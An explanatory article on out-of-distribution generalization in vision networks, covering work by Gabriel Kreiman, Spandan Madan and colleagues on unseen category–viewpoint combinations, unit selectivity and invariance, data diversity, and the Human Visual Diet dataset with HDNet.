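# Gabriel Kreiman on out-of-distribution generalization in neural networks

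## What is out-of-distribution generalization, and what is Kreiman's part in its study?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is a trained model's ability to give correct answers under conditions absent from its training data. In computer vision, these may be unfamiliar viewing angles, lighting or backgrounds. Neural networks that recognize familiar kinds of picture very accurately often fail on unfamiliar ones. Gabriel Kreiman, a neuroscientist at Harvard Medical School, has worked on this problem mainly with Spandan Madan, a computer scientist whose doctorate he co-advised. Kreiman did not co-author a 2022 paper central to the subject, on objects seen from new angles, which Madan wrote with Xavier Boix and seven others.

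### Training and test distributions

A network learns from a finite set of images, called the training set. Statisticians treat that set as a sample from a distribution, which describes how probable each kind of image is. Data from the same range of conditions as the training set are in-distribution, while data from conditions the training set did not contain are out-of-distribution (OOD).

In the usual test, researchers collect images, shuffle them, set some aside and train the network on the rest. Accuracy on the held-out images then shows whether the network has learned more than a list of its training pictures. If f is the network, x an image, y its correct label and P the distribution behind the whole collection, the held-out score estimates

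A_P(f) = Pr[f(x) = y], with (x, y) drawn from P.

The estimate can be very precise, with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points for 10,000 held-out images and an accuracy of 95 percent. But the estimate applies only to accuracy under P. The network may be used under another distribution, Q, which includes conditions that have zero probability under P. Two networks could agree on every image that P can produce, and so have the same held-out score, yet disagree on every image from the new conditions. Testing on more images from P would not reveal the difference. The survey *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same distinction between testing on random samples and using a model on subpopulations or on rare and hypothetical cases.

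The 2022 paper opens with an example involving two cars. In its 2020 preprint, *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues imagine a network whose training pictures always show a Ford Thunderbird head-on and a Mitsubishi Lancer in profile. They ask whether the network can identify both the car and the viewpoint in a side view of the Thunderbird. A category–viewpoint combination is one kind of object seen from one range of angles, and the Thunderbird from the side is a combination missing from training.

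With only two cars, as in this example, a perfect score on held-out pictures can mislead. The network could get one by learning that a side view means "Lancer" and ignoring everything else about the car, because the held-out pictures come from the same two combinations as the training pictures. It would then classify a side view of the Thunderbird as a Lancer. The actual experiments use more categories and angles, each of which appears in training in several pairings, so this shortcut is not available in such a simple form. The example is also a fairly mild case of OOD, because the training pictures include both the Thunderbird and side views, though not together.

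Several of the same researchers later measured the gap directly in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021). They trained networks to tell 50 individual objects apart, such as 50 airplane models. The training images showed some airplanes from every orientation and the others from only a small range. Accuracy settled at 100 percent on the validation images, which were new pictures from the same orientations as in training, but this score did not reveal how the networks would perform on the orientations withheld for the partly seen airplanes. Accuracy on those depended on the angle. Adding more fully seen airplanes helped, but only for new views that amounted to rotating a familiar view within the picture plane.

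### Convolutional networks and their units

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes images in layers, applying the same learned filters across the whole image. Each filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the activity of one unit, the network's counterpart of a neuron. The next layer applies its own filters to these activities, so units in later layers depend on larger parts of the image and can respond to more complicated patterns. The last layers turn the activities into a score for each category. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce errors on the training images.

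Madan and colleagues cite earlier work in which CNNs struggled with flat rotations and even with shifts, although CNNs apply the same filters everywhere in an image. A car that turns in three dimensions is a harder case, since its side is not a shifted copy of its front, and nothing in the architecture guarantees the same response to both. A network that recognizes the car from both angles must have learned units that make this possible.

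### Selectivity, invariance and the 2005 study

Neuroscientists describe such units by their selectivity and invariance. Selectivity is how much more a unit responds to its preferred category than to others. Invariance is how little its response changes when an irrelevant property, such as viewpoint, changes.

Kreiman came to these questions from the study of the brain. According to *Gabriel Kreiman*, his biography at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), he studied physical chemistry in Buenos Aires, earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 2002 under Christof Koch, and then worked with Tomaso Poggio at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He is an associate director of CBMM, a research center. His laboratory combines behavioral measurements, recordings from inside the human brain and computational models. Its aims, according to Harvard Medical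 School's *Gabriel Kreiman*, are to find out how neural circuits compute and to build AI inspired by biology.

The best-known recordings of this kind from Kreiman's early work appear in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), which he co-wrote with Koch and others while at MIT. The researchers recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus. In a first session, the patients looked at roughly 90 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures set off a response, and in a later session showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing they depicted.

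Of 993 units (some single neurons, others small groups that the electrodes could not separate), 132 responded to at least one picture. On average, those 132 responded to only 2.8 percent of the pictures shown. One unit in one patient's left hippocampus fired in response to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and to hardly anything else. Another patient had a unit that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. A written name and a face have no visual features in common, so no simple property of the image can explain that unit's responses.

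To quantify such cases, the researchers measured how well a threshold on a unit's firing separated the pictures of one person from all the other pictures. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. They called a unit invariant if its area was larger than the areas for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 met this criterion, with a median area of 0.94. This measure mixes the two properties defined above, because a unit's area is close to 1 only if the unit responds to the various pictures of its person and stays quiet for other people.

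A unit that is both selective and invariant would help a network recognize an object in a new picture. Suppose a unit responds strongly to the Thunderbird, weakly to other cars, and equally from the front and from the side. The final layers can learn from front views alone that this activity means "Thunderbird", and the rule will still hold when the car turns. A unit that responds to the Thunderbird's grille is selective but not invariant, so it doesn't help when the car is seen from the side. If a unit responds equally to every car, it is invariant but doesn't help identify the car. Madan and colleagues make this argument and cite the 2005 study among the works behind the older hypothesis that selectivity and invariance help generalization.

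The 2005 study offers rather indirect support, because it did not test OOD generalization. The patients already knew the celebrities, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues thought the invariance probably came from earlier experience of very different pictures and words connected with the same person. They also rejected the idea of one neuron for one person, because eight of the 51 units responded to two individuals, or to an individual and an object, and half an hour of pictures samples very little of what a neuron might respond to. The medial temporal lobe is also more involved in memory than in seeing, and patients who lose parts of it on both sides can generally still perceive images.

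Brains contain selective and invariant neurons, but their presence doesn't show whether they keep recognition working in new conditions. This is easier to study in an artificial network, where the experimenter decides exactly which images the network is trained on. Madan, Boix and their co-authors studied such networks and found that units with both properties became more common as accuracy on unseen combinations rose.

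### Who did what

Nine people wrote the 2022 paper, with Madan and Boix as the corresponding authors. These two designed and ran the experiments with Timothy Henry and Jamell Dozier. Boix also supervised the work, together with Hanspeter Pfister, Frédo Durand and Tomotake Sasaki. The other two authors are Helen Ho and Nishchal Bhandari. Fujitsu Laboratories, where Sasaki worked, paid for part of the research.

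Kreiman is connected with the paper through its references and through Madan. The reference list includes two works that Kreiman co-authored, the 2005 study and *Frivolous Units* by Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019). The paper's material also became chapter 3 of Madan's Harvard doctoral thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which Madan names Pfister and Kreiman as his advisors and thanks Boix as a senior mentor and collaborator. Madan writes that Kreiman had taught him for about five years by then, so the mentorship probably overlapped with the work on the 2022 paper. However, Kreiman is not an author of the findings in chapter 3.

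In his thesis, Madan names Kreiman, his advisor, among the academics who question whether humans can truly generalize beyond what they have experienced, and who look for the limits of that ability. AI researchers often treat human vision as the standard that machines fail to reach.

### Kreiman's papers with Boix

*Frivolous Units*, a 2021 conference paper, is about the width of networks. A wider network has more units in each layer and more freedom to memorize its training images, yet its test accuracy does not fall. Kreiman and his six co-authors looked for an explanation in the individual units. Stephen Casper and Boix contributed equally, and Kreiman was the last author.

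They found two kinds of unit that a network can do without. Removing prunable units barely changes the network's output. Redundant units have activities that are weighted sums of the activities of other units in the same layer. An artificial example shows how a network can double in width and compute nothing new. Let u be the activities of the last layer before the output, and θ the weights that turn them into the output, θᵀu. If we copy every unit, so that the activities are [u, u], and give the copies zero weight, so that the weights are [θ, 0], the output is still θᵀu. The copies are both redundant and prunable.

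Casper and colleagues switched off random sets of units in trained networks and counted how many test labels stayed the same. They also counted redundant units with principal component analysis, a statistical method. They compared widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. In all but two cases, the number of units of a given kind more than doubled whenever the width doubled. Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, also developed such units, so their presence doesn't show that a network generalizes. The accuracy tests were also in-distribution. Madan and his co-authors made limited use of the study in the 2022 paper, citing it when doubling a network's width did little for its accuracy on unseen combinations.

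The other joint paper comes closer to OOD generalization. In *Incorporating intrinsic suppression in deep neural networks captures dynamics of adaptation*, Vinken, Boix and Kreiman (2020) modeled how recent experience changes perception. After someone watches a waterfall for a while, for example, still objects seem to drift upward. The researchers gave each unit in AlexNet, a standard CNN, a form of fatigue, so that the more a unit had recently responded, the weaker its next response was. One parameter controlled how quickly the fatigue built up and faded, and another controlled how strongly it suppressed the unit's response. This was enough to reproduce several effects known from animal recordings and human perception, some of which other researchers had attributed to feedback between neurons.

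They then trained smaller networks on a task in which fatigue is useful. Each network received a pattern of visual noise, then a blank frame, then a hand-drawn doodle hidden in the same noise, and had to name the doodle. Networks with fatigue reached 97.9 percent accuracy, compared with 74.8 percent for networks without it. A recurrent network, whose units also pass signals to one another from one moment to the next, did equally well on the usual held-out test.

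The difference appeared when Vinken and colleagues changed the noise between training and testing by making it stronger, shifting its average brightness, or drawing it from a different statistical distribution. The networks with fatigue kept working and the recurrent network did not, even when both had the same number of parameters. This OOD test is a good demonstration that networks with equal in-distribution scores can behave very differently on other data. However, it covered only small networks, simple doodles and changes in noise, not changes in viewpoint. The three researchers also did not rule out a role for recurrent connections in the brain.

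Boix's two joint papers with Kreiman list his affiliations as Boston Children's Hospital at Harvard Medical School, CBMM and MIT. The 2022 paper lists only CBMM and MIT. *D3* (Rahimi, D'Amario and colleagues, 2023), a study of training data for networks that answer questions about images, lists him at MIT and Fujitsu Research of America. The current version of the paper by Cooper and colleagues, which cites work from 2025, lists only Fujitsu Research of America. Describing him as Kreiman's colleague at Harvard is therefore accurate for the two joint papers but out of date for the later work.

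Kreiman has published more work with Madan. ML Anthology's *Kreiman, Gabriel*, which lists his papers at machine-learning conferences and workshops, includes four they wrote together, all with Kreiman as last author. The first, from 2021, is about the role of context in object recognition. Two from 2024 explicitly address OOD generalization: one is about training networks on images closer to human visual experience, and the other is about testing models that predict the responses of neurons in the visual cortex. The fourth, from 2025, is about OOD generalization in agents that learn by trial and error.

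## When can a network recognize an object from an unseen angle, and how does it do so?

To learn when a CNN can recognize an unseen combination of object category and viewpoint, Madan and colleagues controlled which combinations each network saw in training. They arranged every dataset as a square grid with one row per category and one column per viewpoint, so each cell contained all the images of one combination.

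### The grid and its held-out cells

One dataset came from iLab-2M, a collection of photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. The researchers used six categories (bus, car, helicopter, monster truck, plane and tank) and six horizontal angles, for 36 combinations. They excluded six combinations from training and used them for the out-of-distribution test. Each category and each angle appeared in exactly one of these six.

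The other 30 cells supplied the training images. At 50 percent data diversity, a training set drew on 18 cells, three in each row and three in each column. At the maximum, 83 percent, it drew on all 30. Every training set had 70,000 images, or about 3,900 per cell with 18 cells and about 2,300 with 30. Keeping the total fixed separated the effect of seeing more combinations from the effect of seeing more images.

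Photographs from the internet don't allow this kind of control, so the team also built a dataset with computer graphics. Biased-Cars has 15,000 photorealistic images of five car models in a simulated city. The lighting and backgrounds vary, and pedestrians, trees and street furniture sometimes hide part of the car. The viewpoints run from the front of the car to its side, in five bins of 18 degrees. The five models and five bins make 25 cells. The researchers held out five of these and trained each network on 3,400 images. Two simpler datasets consisted of handwritten digits, with nine positions or nine sizes in place of viewpoints.

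Each network had to predict both the category and the viewpoint. The main score was the geometric mean of the two accuracies (the square root of their product). A network that got 90 percent of the categories and 40 percent of the viewpoints right would score 60 percent. Random guessing on iLab would score about 17 percent.

### More combinations, the same number of images

On all four datasets, accuracy on held-out combinations of category and viewpoint rose substantially as the training set covered more combinations. In-distribution accuracy fell somewhat. Madan and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety within each category and viewpoint, which makes the task harder for the same number of images. A developer who compared training sets only by in-distribution accuracy would therefore tend to choose the narrower one, which leads to lower accuracy on unseen combinations.

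One likely reason for the OOD gain is that a wider training set makes shortcuts less useful. With 18 iLab cells, each angle appears with only three of the six categories, so a network can rule out half the categories from the angle alone. On a held-out cell, this shortcut always rules out the correct category. With 30 cells, the angle rules out only one category, so the network gains little from using it.

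Training on more cells may also help because some of them are bound to lie close to the held-out ones. When a Biased-Cars network trains on all 20 available cells, each car lacks a single 18-degree bin, and no test view is more than 18 degrees from a training view of the same car. To check this explanation, the researchers began with the cells nearest in angle to the test cells, then added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the test cells still rose. In a video about the paper, Madan and colleagues describe this as a surprise, and Madan says that "even dissimilar diversity is better than less diversity but similar data". Distant views therefore add something, but the nearby views stayed in the training set in smaller numbers, so the experiment doesn't establish that a network can do without them.

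Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) have since independently reached a similar conclusion about diversity in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*. They varied the amount of data, the variety of concepts and the share of concept combinations covered, and found that generalization to new combinations depended on the diversity of the data rather than the amount. They also tested DINO and CLIP, two widely used models pretrained on large image collections. Both did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, so the problem is not limited to small networks trained from scratch.

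### One network or two

Engineers have often trained one network to recognize both an object's category and its viewpoint, expecting these related tasks to help each other. Madan and colleagues compared this Shared architecture, in which the tasks share all convolutional layers and only the last layers differ, with a Separate architecture that uses one network per task. In-distribution, Shared networks did as well as Separate ones or slightly better, as earlier work would suggest. On the held-out combinations of category and viewpoint, Separate networks did much better.

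The researchers repeated the comparison with five standard CNN designs (ResNet-18, ResNeXt, WideResNet, Inception v3 and DenseNet) and got the same result each time. They also built versions of ResNet-18 that shared only the first one, two or three blocks of layers before dividing. OOD accuracy fell as the two tasks shared more layers.

A Separate pair has twice as many units as a Shared network of the same width, which could have explained its advantage, but doubling the Shared network's width made almost no difference. The researchers also cut the Separate networks to a quarter of their normal width and made the Shared network four times as wide. The Separate pair then had one-eighth as many units as the Shared network and still did much better. Separate networks also beat Shared ones that had learned one task first and the other afterwards. The number of images did not change the outcome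 either. The curves in Madan's thesis run from 8,750 to 70,000 images for iLab, and Separate networks lead throughout.

These comparisons thoroughly test which option is better, but not whether either is good enough to use. On UIUC 3D, a small dataset with 1,700 training images, both trends reappeared, but OOD accuracy was low. It stayed low even when the researchers trained on all the images outside the test cells, about 4,500. Design details can matter as much as the data. In the experiment with digits in different positions, ResNet-18's accuracy at naming digits in unseen positions dropped to baseline without its final pooling step, which combines each filter's activity across the image.

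### How to measure specialization

Madan and colleagues suggest that the two tasks compete for units. Units that are selective to a car and invariant to its angle help to name the car, but naming the angle requires units that are selective to the angle and invariant to the car, and no unit can be both. In a Separate pair, each network can discard the information its task doesn't need, but the common layers of a Shared network have to keep both kinds.

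To test this idea, the researchers gave every unit a grid of its own. They divided the unit's activity by its highest value for any image, averaged the results within each category–viewpoint combination, and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. Let a_ij be the entry for category i and viewpoint j. The unit's preferred category is the row with the largest sum. If â is the average of that row and ā the average of all the other rows, the selectivity to category is

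S_c = (â − ā) / (â + ā).

The invariance to viewpoint depends on how much the entries vary within the preferred row:

I_v = 1 − (largest entry − smallest entry).

The specialization score is the geometric mean of the two:

Γ = √(S_c × I_v).

Swapping the rows and columns gives the selectivity to viewpoint, S_v, and the invariance to category, I_c. If S_c is larger than S_v, the unit counts as a category unit and gets the score above. Otherwise it counts as a viewpoint unit, with a score of √(S_v × I_c).

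Two invented units, A and B, are equally selective but get very different scores.

| Category | A, front | A, angled | A, side | B, front | B, angled | B, side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lancer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Third car | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Both units prefer the Thunderbird. Unit A's responses average 0.9 in the Thunderbird row and 0.15 in the other rows, so its selectivity is 0.75/1.05, or 0.71. Unit B's averages are 0.4 and about 0.067, which give the same selectivity. But unit A's responses to the Thunderbird differ by at most 0.2, which gives an invariance of 0.8, while unit B's differ by 0.9, which gives 0.1. The specialization scores are about 0.76 for unit A and 0.27 for unit B.

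Suppose the side view of the Thunderbird is missing from training. Unit A responds to it at 0.8, and its highest response to any other car is 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 learned from the other views still identifies the car. Unit B, which detects only the combination of the Thunderbird and the front view, responds to the side view at 0.1. It responds at the same level to some views of other cars, so no threshold can separate the two.

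In trained networks, the median specialization score in the last convolutional layer rose with data diversity and was higher in Separate networks than in Shared ones. OOD accuracy followed the same two trends. The differences were much larger for invariance than for selectivity, so the poorer networks mostly lacked units like A that keep responding when the angle changes. Shared networks also specialized, though less completely, with about half the units becoming category units and half viewpoint units.

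### Does specialization cause the improvement?

Specialization and OOD accuracy rise together, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other. More diverse training data might increase both independently. Madan and colleagues call their evidence correlational in their list of limitations, and Madan repeats the list in an appendix to the thesis.

Some of the correlation between invariance and accuracy on held-out combinations is probably built into the invariance score, because a unit's grid includes those combinations. If a unit stops responding to its preferred car at the held-out angle, its invariance falls, and the network also becomes more likely to get that car wrong.

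A better test would change the invariance and measure the effect on accuracy. *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (2021) describes a training method of this kind. It takes random pairs of training images from the same category and penalizes the distance between the activities they produce in an intermediate layer, which pushes the network to respond similarly to different views of an object. This is closer to a causal test, but both images in a pair come from the training conditions, and the penalty may change more than the network's invariance.

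However, invariance in single units can't be the only route to robustness. In *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* (2020), networks were trained on transformed images of some categories and only ordinary images of others. As the number of categories with transformed images grew, networks became both more invariant and more accurate on transformed images of the remaining categories. But for geometric transformations, networks could be accurate without being invariant, and the study does not identify the mechanism.

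The work of Uselis and colleagues suggests what another route might look like. They found that wider coverage of combinations pushes models toward an additive structure, in which the activity of a whole layer is the sum of one part for each concept. If the activities for a car and a viewpoint add up in this way, three known combinations determine a fourth:

Thunderbird from the side = Thunderbird from the front + Lancer from the side − Lancer from the front.

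They proved that such a structure allows perfect generalization from few observed combinations. A layer of perfectly specialized units is additive because each unit carries only one of the two parts. But a layer can also be additive when every unit mixes category and viewpoint, and it would then get low specialization scores while containing the same information. Madan and his co-authors allow for this possibility by acknowledging that they analyze units one at a time, assume that a unit should prefer a single category or viewpoint, and may miss other ways to generalize.

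In the same list, Madan and colleagues note that all the objects were rigid. An animal can change its posture while the viewpoint stays the same, which would add another dimension to the grid. A symmetrical object has fewer distinct views than the grid has viewpoints. They also mention scenes with several objects and less regular ways of choosing the held-out cells as questions for later work.

Perhaps the most important restriction is that in the main tests every category and every viewpoint appeared in training in some combination. One supplementary experiment went further by having networks judge the viewpoint of four new car models and name familiar cars seen from between the side and the back, a range missing from training. Diversity and Separate networks also helped there.

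### Objects seen from only a few orientations

The follow-up by Cooper and colleagues, which is also chapter 4 of Madan's thesis, set a harder task. The researchers varied the number of fully seen objects, those shown from every orientation, from 10 to 40 out of 50, but kept the total at 200,000 images. The partly seen objects appeared only in a narrow band of orientations, such as airplanes with their noses pointing down. Besides airplanes and cars, the researchers used asymmetric shapes made of blocks, like those in classic psychology experiments on mental rotation.

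They measured accuracy separately for each orientation and then tried to predict the pattern from geometry. Suppose an object turns by an angle φ, about an axis e, from an orientation it had in training. Two quantities describe the turn:

A = 1 − φ/π, which is high for small turns, and

E = |c · e|, where c is the camera direction. E is 1 if the object rotates only within the picture plane.

For each new orientation, the researchers took the highest value of A and the highest value of E over all the training orientations. They added a term for similar silhouettes, such as those of an airplane seen from the front and from the back. They fitted the weights of these terms to the measured accuracies, and the resulting predictions correlated with those accuracies at more than 0.8 in every condition.

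If a car that a network has seen only from the side tips onto its nose, the car turns by 90 degrees within the picture, so A is 0.5 and E is 1. If the car instead turns to face the camera, the angle is still 90 degrees and A is still 0.5, but E is 0. The networks learned to handle only the first of these turns. On the orientations that the model classified as hard, accuracy stayed at chance level or below. Cooper and colleagues suspect this is because parts of an object hide other parts when it turns in depth. Another possible reason is the shortcut described earlier, since the networks had seen only the other objects in those orientations and may have learned to choose among them.

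This seems to conflict with Biased-Cars, where the cars also turn in depth and networks did generalize. The training sets explain much of the difference. In Biased-Cars, a network with high data diversity saw each car from most angles between front and side and had to fill an 18-degree gap. The partly seen airplanes had no such views around the gap. The 2022 result is therefore good evidence that networks can fill in missing combinations, but much weaker evidence that they can work out how a new object looks from the other side.

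The pattern also appeared in a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on convolution. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, made no meaningful difference. The networks were fairly small, though, and all learned from labeled images. People and other primates can recognize objects rotated in depth, so the failure isn't a limit of vision in general.

Cooper and colleagues also measured each unit's invariance by comparing its average response to an object in its training orientations with its response in new ones. Invariance was higher for the orientations that networks handled well. For partly seen objects, it closely followed the invariance for fully seen objects, usually within about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that units learn to detect features, such as a shape common to several airplanes, from all the angles at which the fully seen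 objects show them. These units then help the network recognize a partly seen airplane with the same feature, without further training. For fully seen objects, accuracy was near perfect whether invariance was high or low, which makes sense because a network that has seen every view can learn a different set of units for each. Invariance matters when some views are missing, though the evidence for this is again correlational.

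### Searching for the changes a unit tolerates

In all these studies, the researchers chose in advance which change to test, usually a change of angle. A unit may tolerate many other changes that they didn't think to test. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), which Kreiman co-authored, describes a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze that looks for such changes. Tausani and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

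The method starts from a reference image that strongly excites one unit. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts lists of 4,096 numbers, which an image generator turns into pictures. The algorithm searches for pictures that differ as much as possible from the reference at an earlier stage of the network (the stretch) while changing the unit's response as little as possible (the squeeze). The earlier stage can be the pixels or any layer between them and the unit. The algorithm needs only the measured responses, not the network's weights, so neuroscientists could in principle apply it to neurons in a living brain. So far, Tausani and colleagues have only simulated this by giving the method access to a small fraction of a network's units.

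They tested 77 output units of ResNet50, each of which stands for a category such as "cup". The network had undergone adversarial training, in which it learned from images altered to fool it. The pictures that the method found differed more from the reference in their pixels than typical ImageNet photographs differ from one another. These pictures reduced the units' responses by 34 percent on average, but the most extreme rotations, shifts and changes of size reduced them much more while altering the pixels less. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and color, and stretching a deep layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects.

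Twenty-five people then tried to identify such pictures, choosing among 12 categories. They recognized pictures from the adversarially trained network more often than those from a standard one, but this advantage shrank when the stretch was in deeper layers, where changes of viewpoint appear. The network's units thus responded to some pictures as the same object even though people could no longer see it in them.

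This shows a limit of Madan and colleagues' invariance score, which covers only the changes in the grid. A unit can score high because it ignores the viewpoint, even if it also ignores features that people need to recognize the object. Tausani and colleagues did not measure whether networks with more humanlike tolerance do better on unseen combinations.

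## Does training data closer to human experience help?

Madan, Kreiman and three co-authors extended the study of data diversity from grids of toy vehicles and cars to furnished rooms. They asked how much of the gap between human and machine vision comes from a network's visual diet (the visual experience it learns from) rather than from how it processes images. The work began as a benchmark by Madan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *What makes domain generalization hard?* A revision in January 2024 made the visual diet its main subject. Chapter 10 of Madan's thesis presents this version as "Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet".

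### A dataset modeled on human experience

The study copies two features of human experience. People repeatedly see the same few places in different light, from different positions and with different surfaces, for example after someone paints a wall. They also see objects in their surroundings. ImageNet, by contrast, mostly has one photograph per scene, often with a single object filling the middle.

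To imitate human visual experience, the researchers built the Human Visual Diet (HVD) dataset. They reconstructed 1,288 scenes from ScanNet, a collection of video scans of real interiors, as 3D models. They then rendered the scenes under 15 sets of conditions, called domains, with five each for lighting, materials and viewpoint. The material domains split 250 surface materials, such as woods, fabrics, tiles and metals, into five non-overlapping sets of 50. The viewpoint domains differ in the camera's vertical angle to the object. For each type of change, the researchers held one domain out of training and used it as the OOD test. The dataset has about 300,000 images, with objects from 13 indoor categories.

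The resemblance to human experience is fairly loose. The researchers assigned materials to objects at random, so a sofa could be covered in floor tiles, which few children ever see. The dataset also consists of labeled still images. Madan and his co-authors name depth, occlusion and motion among the features of human vision that deserve further study.

### Real diversity and its substitutes

The first experiments used ResNet-18 on pictures cropped to a single object. The researchers increased the number of training domains from one to four but kept the total number of images fixed. For viewpoint, this meant either 15,000 images from one domain or 3,750 from each of four. They repeated the test on Semantic-iLab, a modified version of the toy-vehicle photographs. The table gives the accuracy on the held-out domain.

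| Type of change | HVD, one domain | HVD, four domains | Semantic-iLab, one domain | Semantic-iLab, four domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Materials | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Viewpoint | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

Diverse training data therefore helps with changes in lighting and materials as well as with new category–viewpoint combinations. Viewpoint remained the hardest change, as one might expect from Cooper and colleagues' work on objects rotated in depth. Unlike a new viewpoint, new lighting or a new material leaves an object's outline unchanged.

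Collecting such data is laborious, so the researchers also tried easier substitutes. Ordinary augmentation makes new training images by rotating, rescaling or changing the contrast of existing ones. Networks trained on one domain with augmentation did worse on all three types of change than networks trained on four domains without it, even though augmentation produced up to 50 times as many distinct images, by Madan's estimate. This makes sense, because turning a photograph of a chair on its side does not reveal the top of the seat.

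Style transfer, which gives an image the colors and textures of another while keeping the outlines of objects, was also a poor substitute for real material variety. Networks trained on one material domain and several style-transferred copies of it did worse on unseen materials than networks trained on several real material domains. (The "real" materials in HVD are computer graphics, but they model how a surface reflects light.) In Semantic-iLab, however, the researchers changed the materials with style transfer, so the rise from 0.36 to 0.96 shows only that training on style-transferred materials helps with other style-transferred materials.

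Diversity of one type was also a weak replacement for another. When networks trained on one type of change, such as lighting, were tested on another, such as viewpoint, their accuracy was in most cases lower by 10 percent or more than that of networks trained on the type being tested. So a developer would need to know which changes matter before collecting the data.

### How HDNet uses the surroundings

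The cropped pictures leave out the second feature of the human diet, the surroundings. To use them, the researchers built the Human Diet Network (HDNet), which has two streams. One receives a crop of the target object and the other receives the whole image. A transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of its input to combine, merges the two and produces a set of category probabilities, y_tc. The object stream also makes its own prediction, y_t, with a confidence p between 0 and 1. The final prediction is a weighted average:

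y = p·y_t + (1 − p)·y_tc.

If the object is easy to recognize, p is high and the surroundings have little influence. This is meant to keep misleading surroundings from causing errors.

HDNet also trains with a contrastive loss, a penalty that pulls together the network's internal descriptions of objects from the same category and pushes apart those of different categories. Each batch contains pairs of images of the same scene under different conditions, such as a table in wood and in metal. Let z_m be the description of image m, scaled to length 1, and let K be the set of other images in the batch with the same category. The penalty for image m is

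L_m = −(1/|K|) Σ_k log [exp(z_m·z_k/τ) / Σ_a exp(z_m·z_a/τ)],

where k runs over K, a runs over all the other images, and τ is 0.1. Suppose the batch has only one other table, with a similarity z_m·z_k of 0.9, and one chair, with a similarity of 0.5. The fraction is then about 0.98 and the penalty about 0.02. If the two similarities were swapped, the penalty would be about 4.

When trained on four domains, HDNet scored 0.98 on unseen lighting, 0.94 on unseen materials and 0.83 on unseen viewpoints. Methods designed specifically for OOD generalization did worse, scoring 0.74 to 0.75 on unseen materials, for example. Madan, Li and colleagues reported an improvement of up to 18 percent in *Improving out-of-distribution generalization by mimicking the human visual diet*, a short version for a 2024 workshop.

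That comparison probably overstates HDNet's advantage. ERM, one of the competing methods, is ordinary training that minimizes the average error. It scored 0.75 on materials, while the plain ResNet-18 in the table above reached 0.89 with the same number of domains. In the 2022 version, ERM scored 0.748 with one material domain and 0.749 with five, so it gained almost nothing from the diversity that helped ResNet-18 so much. Poorly chosen settings for the competing methods could explain this, and HDNet's lead over a well-trained ordinary network may be closer to 5 points on materials.

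The workshop abstract also reports that the gains came with 1,000 times less training data. But according to the thesis, the networks in the lighting, material and viewpoint tests had already been trained on ImageNet, so they received the human-like diet in addition to internet images. For the "machine diet", the researchers used cropped pictures from a single rendered domain. They did not compare a network trained only on one diet with a network trained only on the other.

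### How strong is the evidence for context?

To test whether surroundings help other networks, Madan and colleagues gave ResNet-18 and a vision transformer a second stream for the whole image. Their results table shows large gains, and according to its caption, all the scores come from training on four domains. But the table lists 0.85, 0.64 and 0.63 for the one-stream ResNet. In the paper's text, those are the scores for training on one domain, and the scores for four domains are 0.94, 0.89 and 0.73. The mismatch is in both the January 2024 revision and the thesis.

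| Type of change | One stream, according to the table | One stream with four domains, according to the text | Two streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Materials | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Viewpoint | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If the text is right, the table compares a one-stream network trained on one domain with a two-stream network trained on four, and the improvement it attributes to context came from data diversity. With equally diverse training data, context would have raised the score by 1 point on lighting and lowered it by 1 point on viewpoint and 6 points on materials. If the caption is right, the gains from context are real, but the reported gains from diversity need another source. The exact match in all three rows makes a copying error in the table more likely. The vision transformer's scores rose from 0.91, 0.78 and 0.77 to 0.97, 0.92 and 0.83, but the text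 gives no separate four-domain figures to check its one-stream scores against.

Two other tests provide better evidence because they change HDNet's input but not its architecture. In one, the researchers gave both streams only the cropped object. Accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.97 on lighting, from 0.94 to 0.85 on materials and from 0.82 to 0.77 on viewpoint. In the other, they kept the object sharp and blurred its surroundings during both training and testing. The heaviest blur reduced accuracy to 0.94, 0.83 and 0.76, respectively. On materials and viewpoint, the two ways of removing context gave nearly the same accuracy, which is fairly convincing evidence that HDNet uses the surroundings. The contrastive loss contributed less, adding 5 points on materials, 3 on viewpoint and none on lighting.

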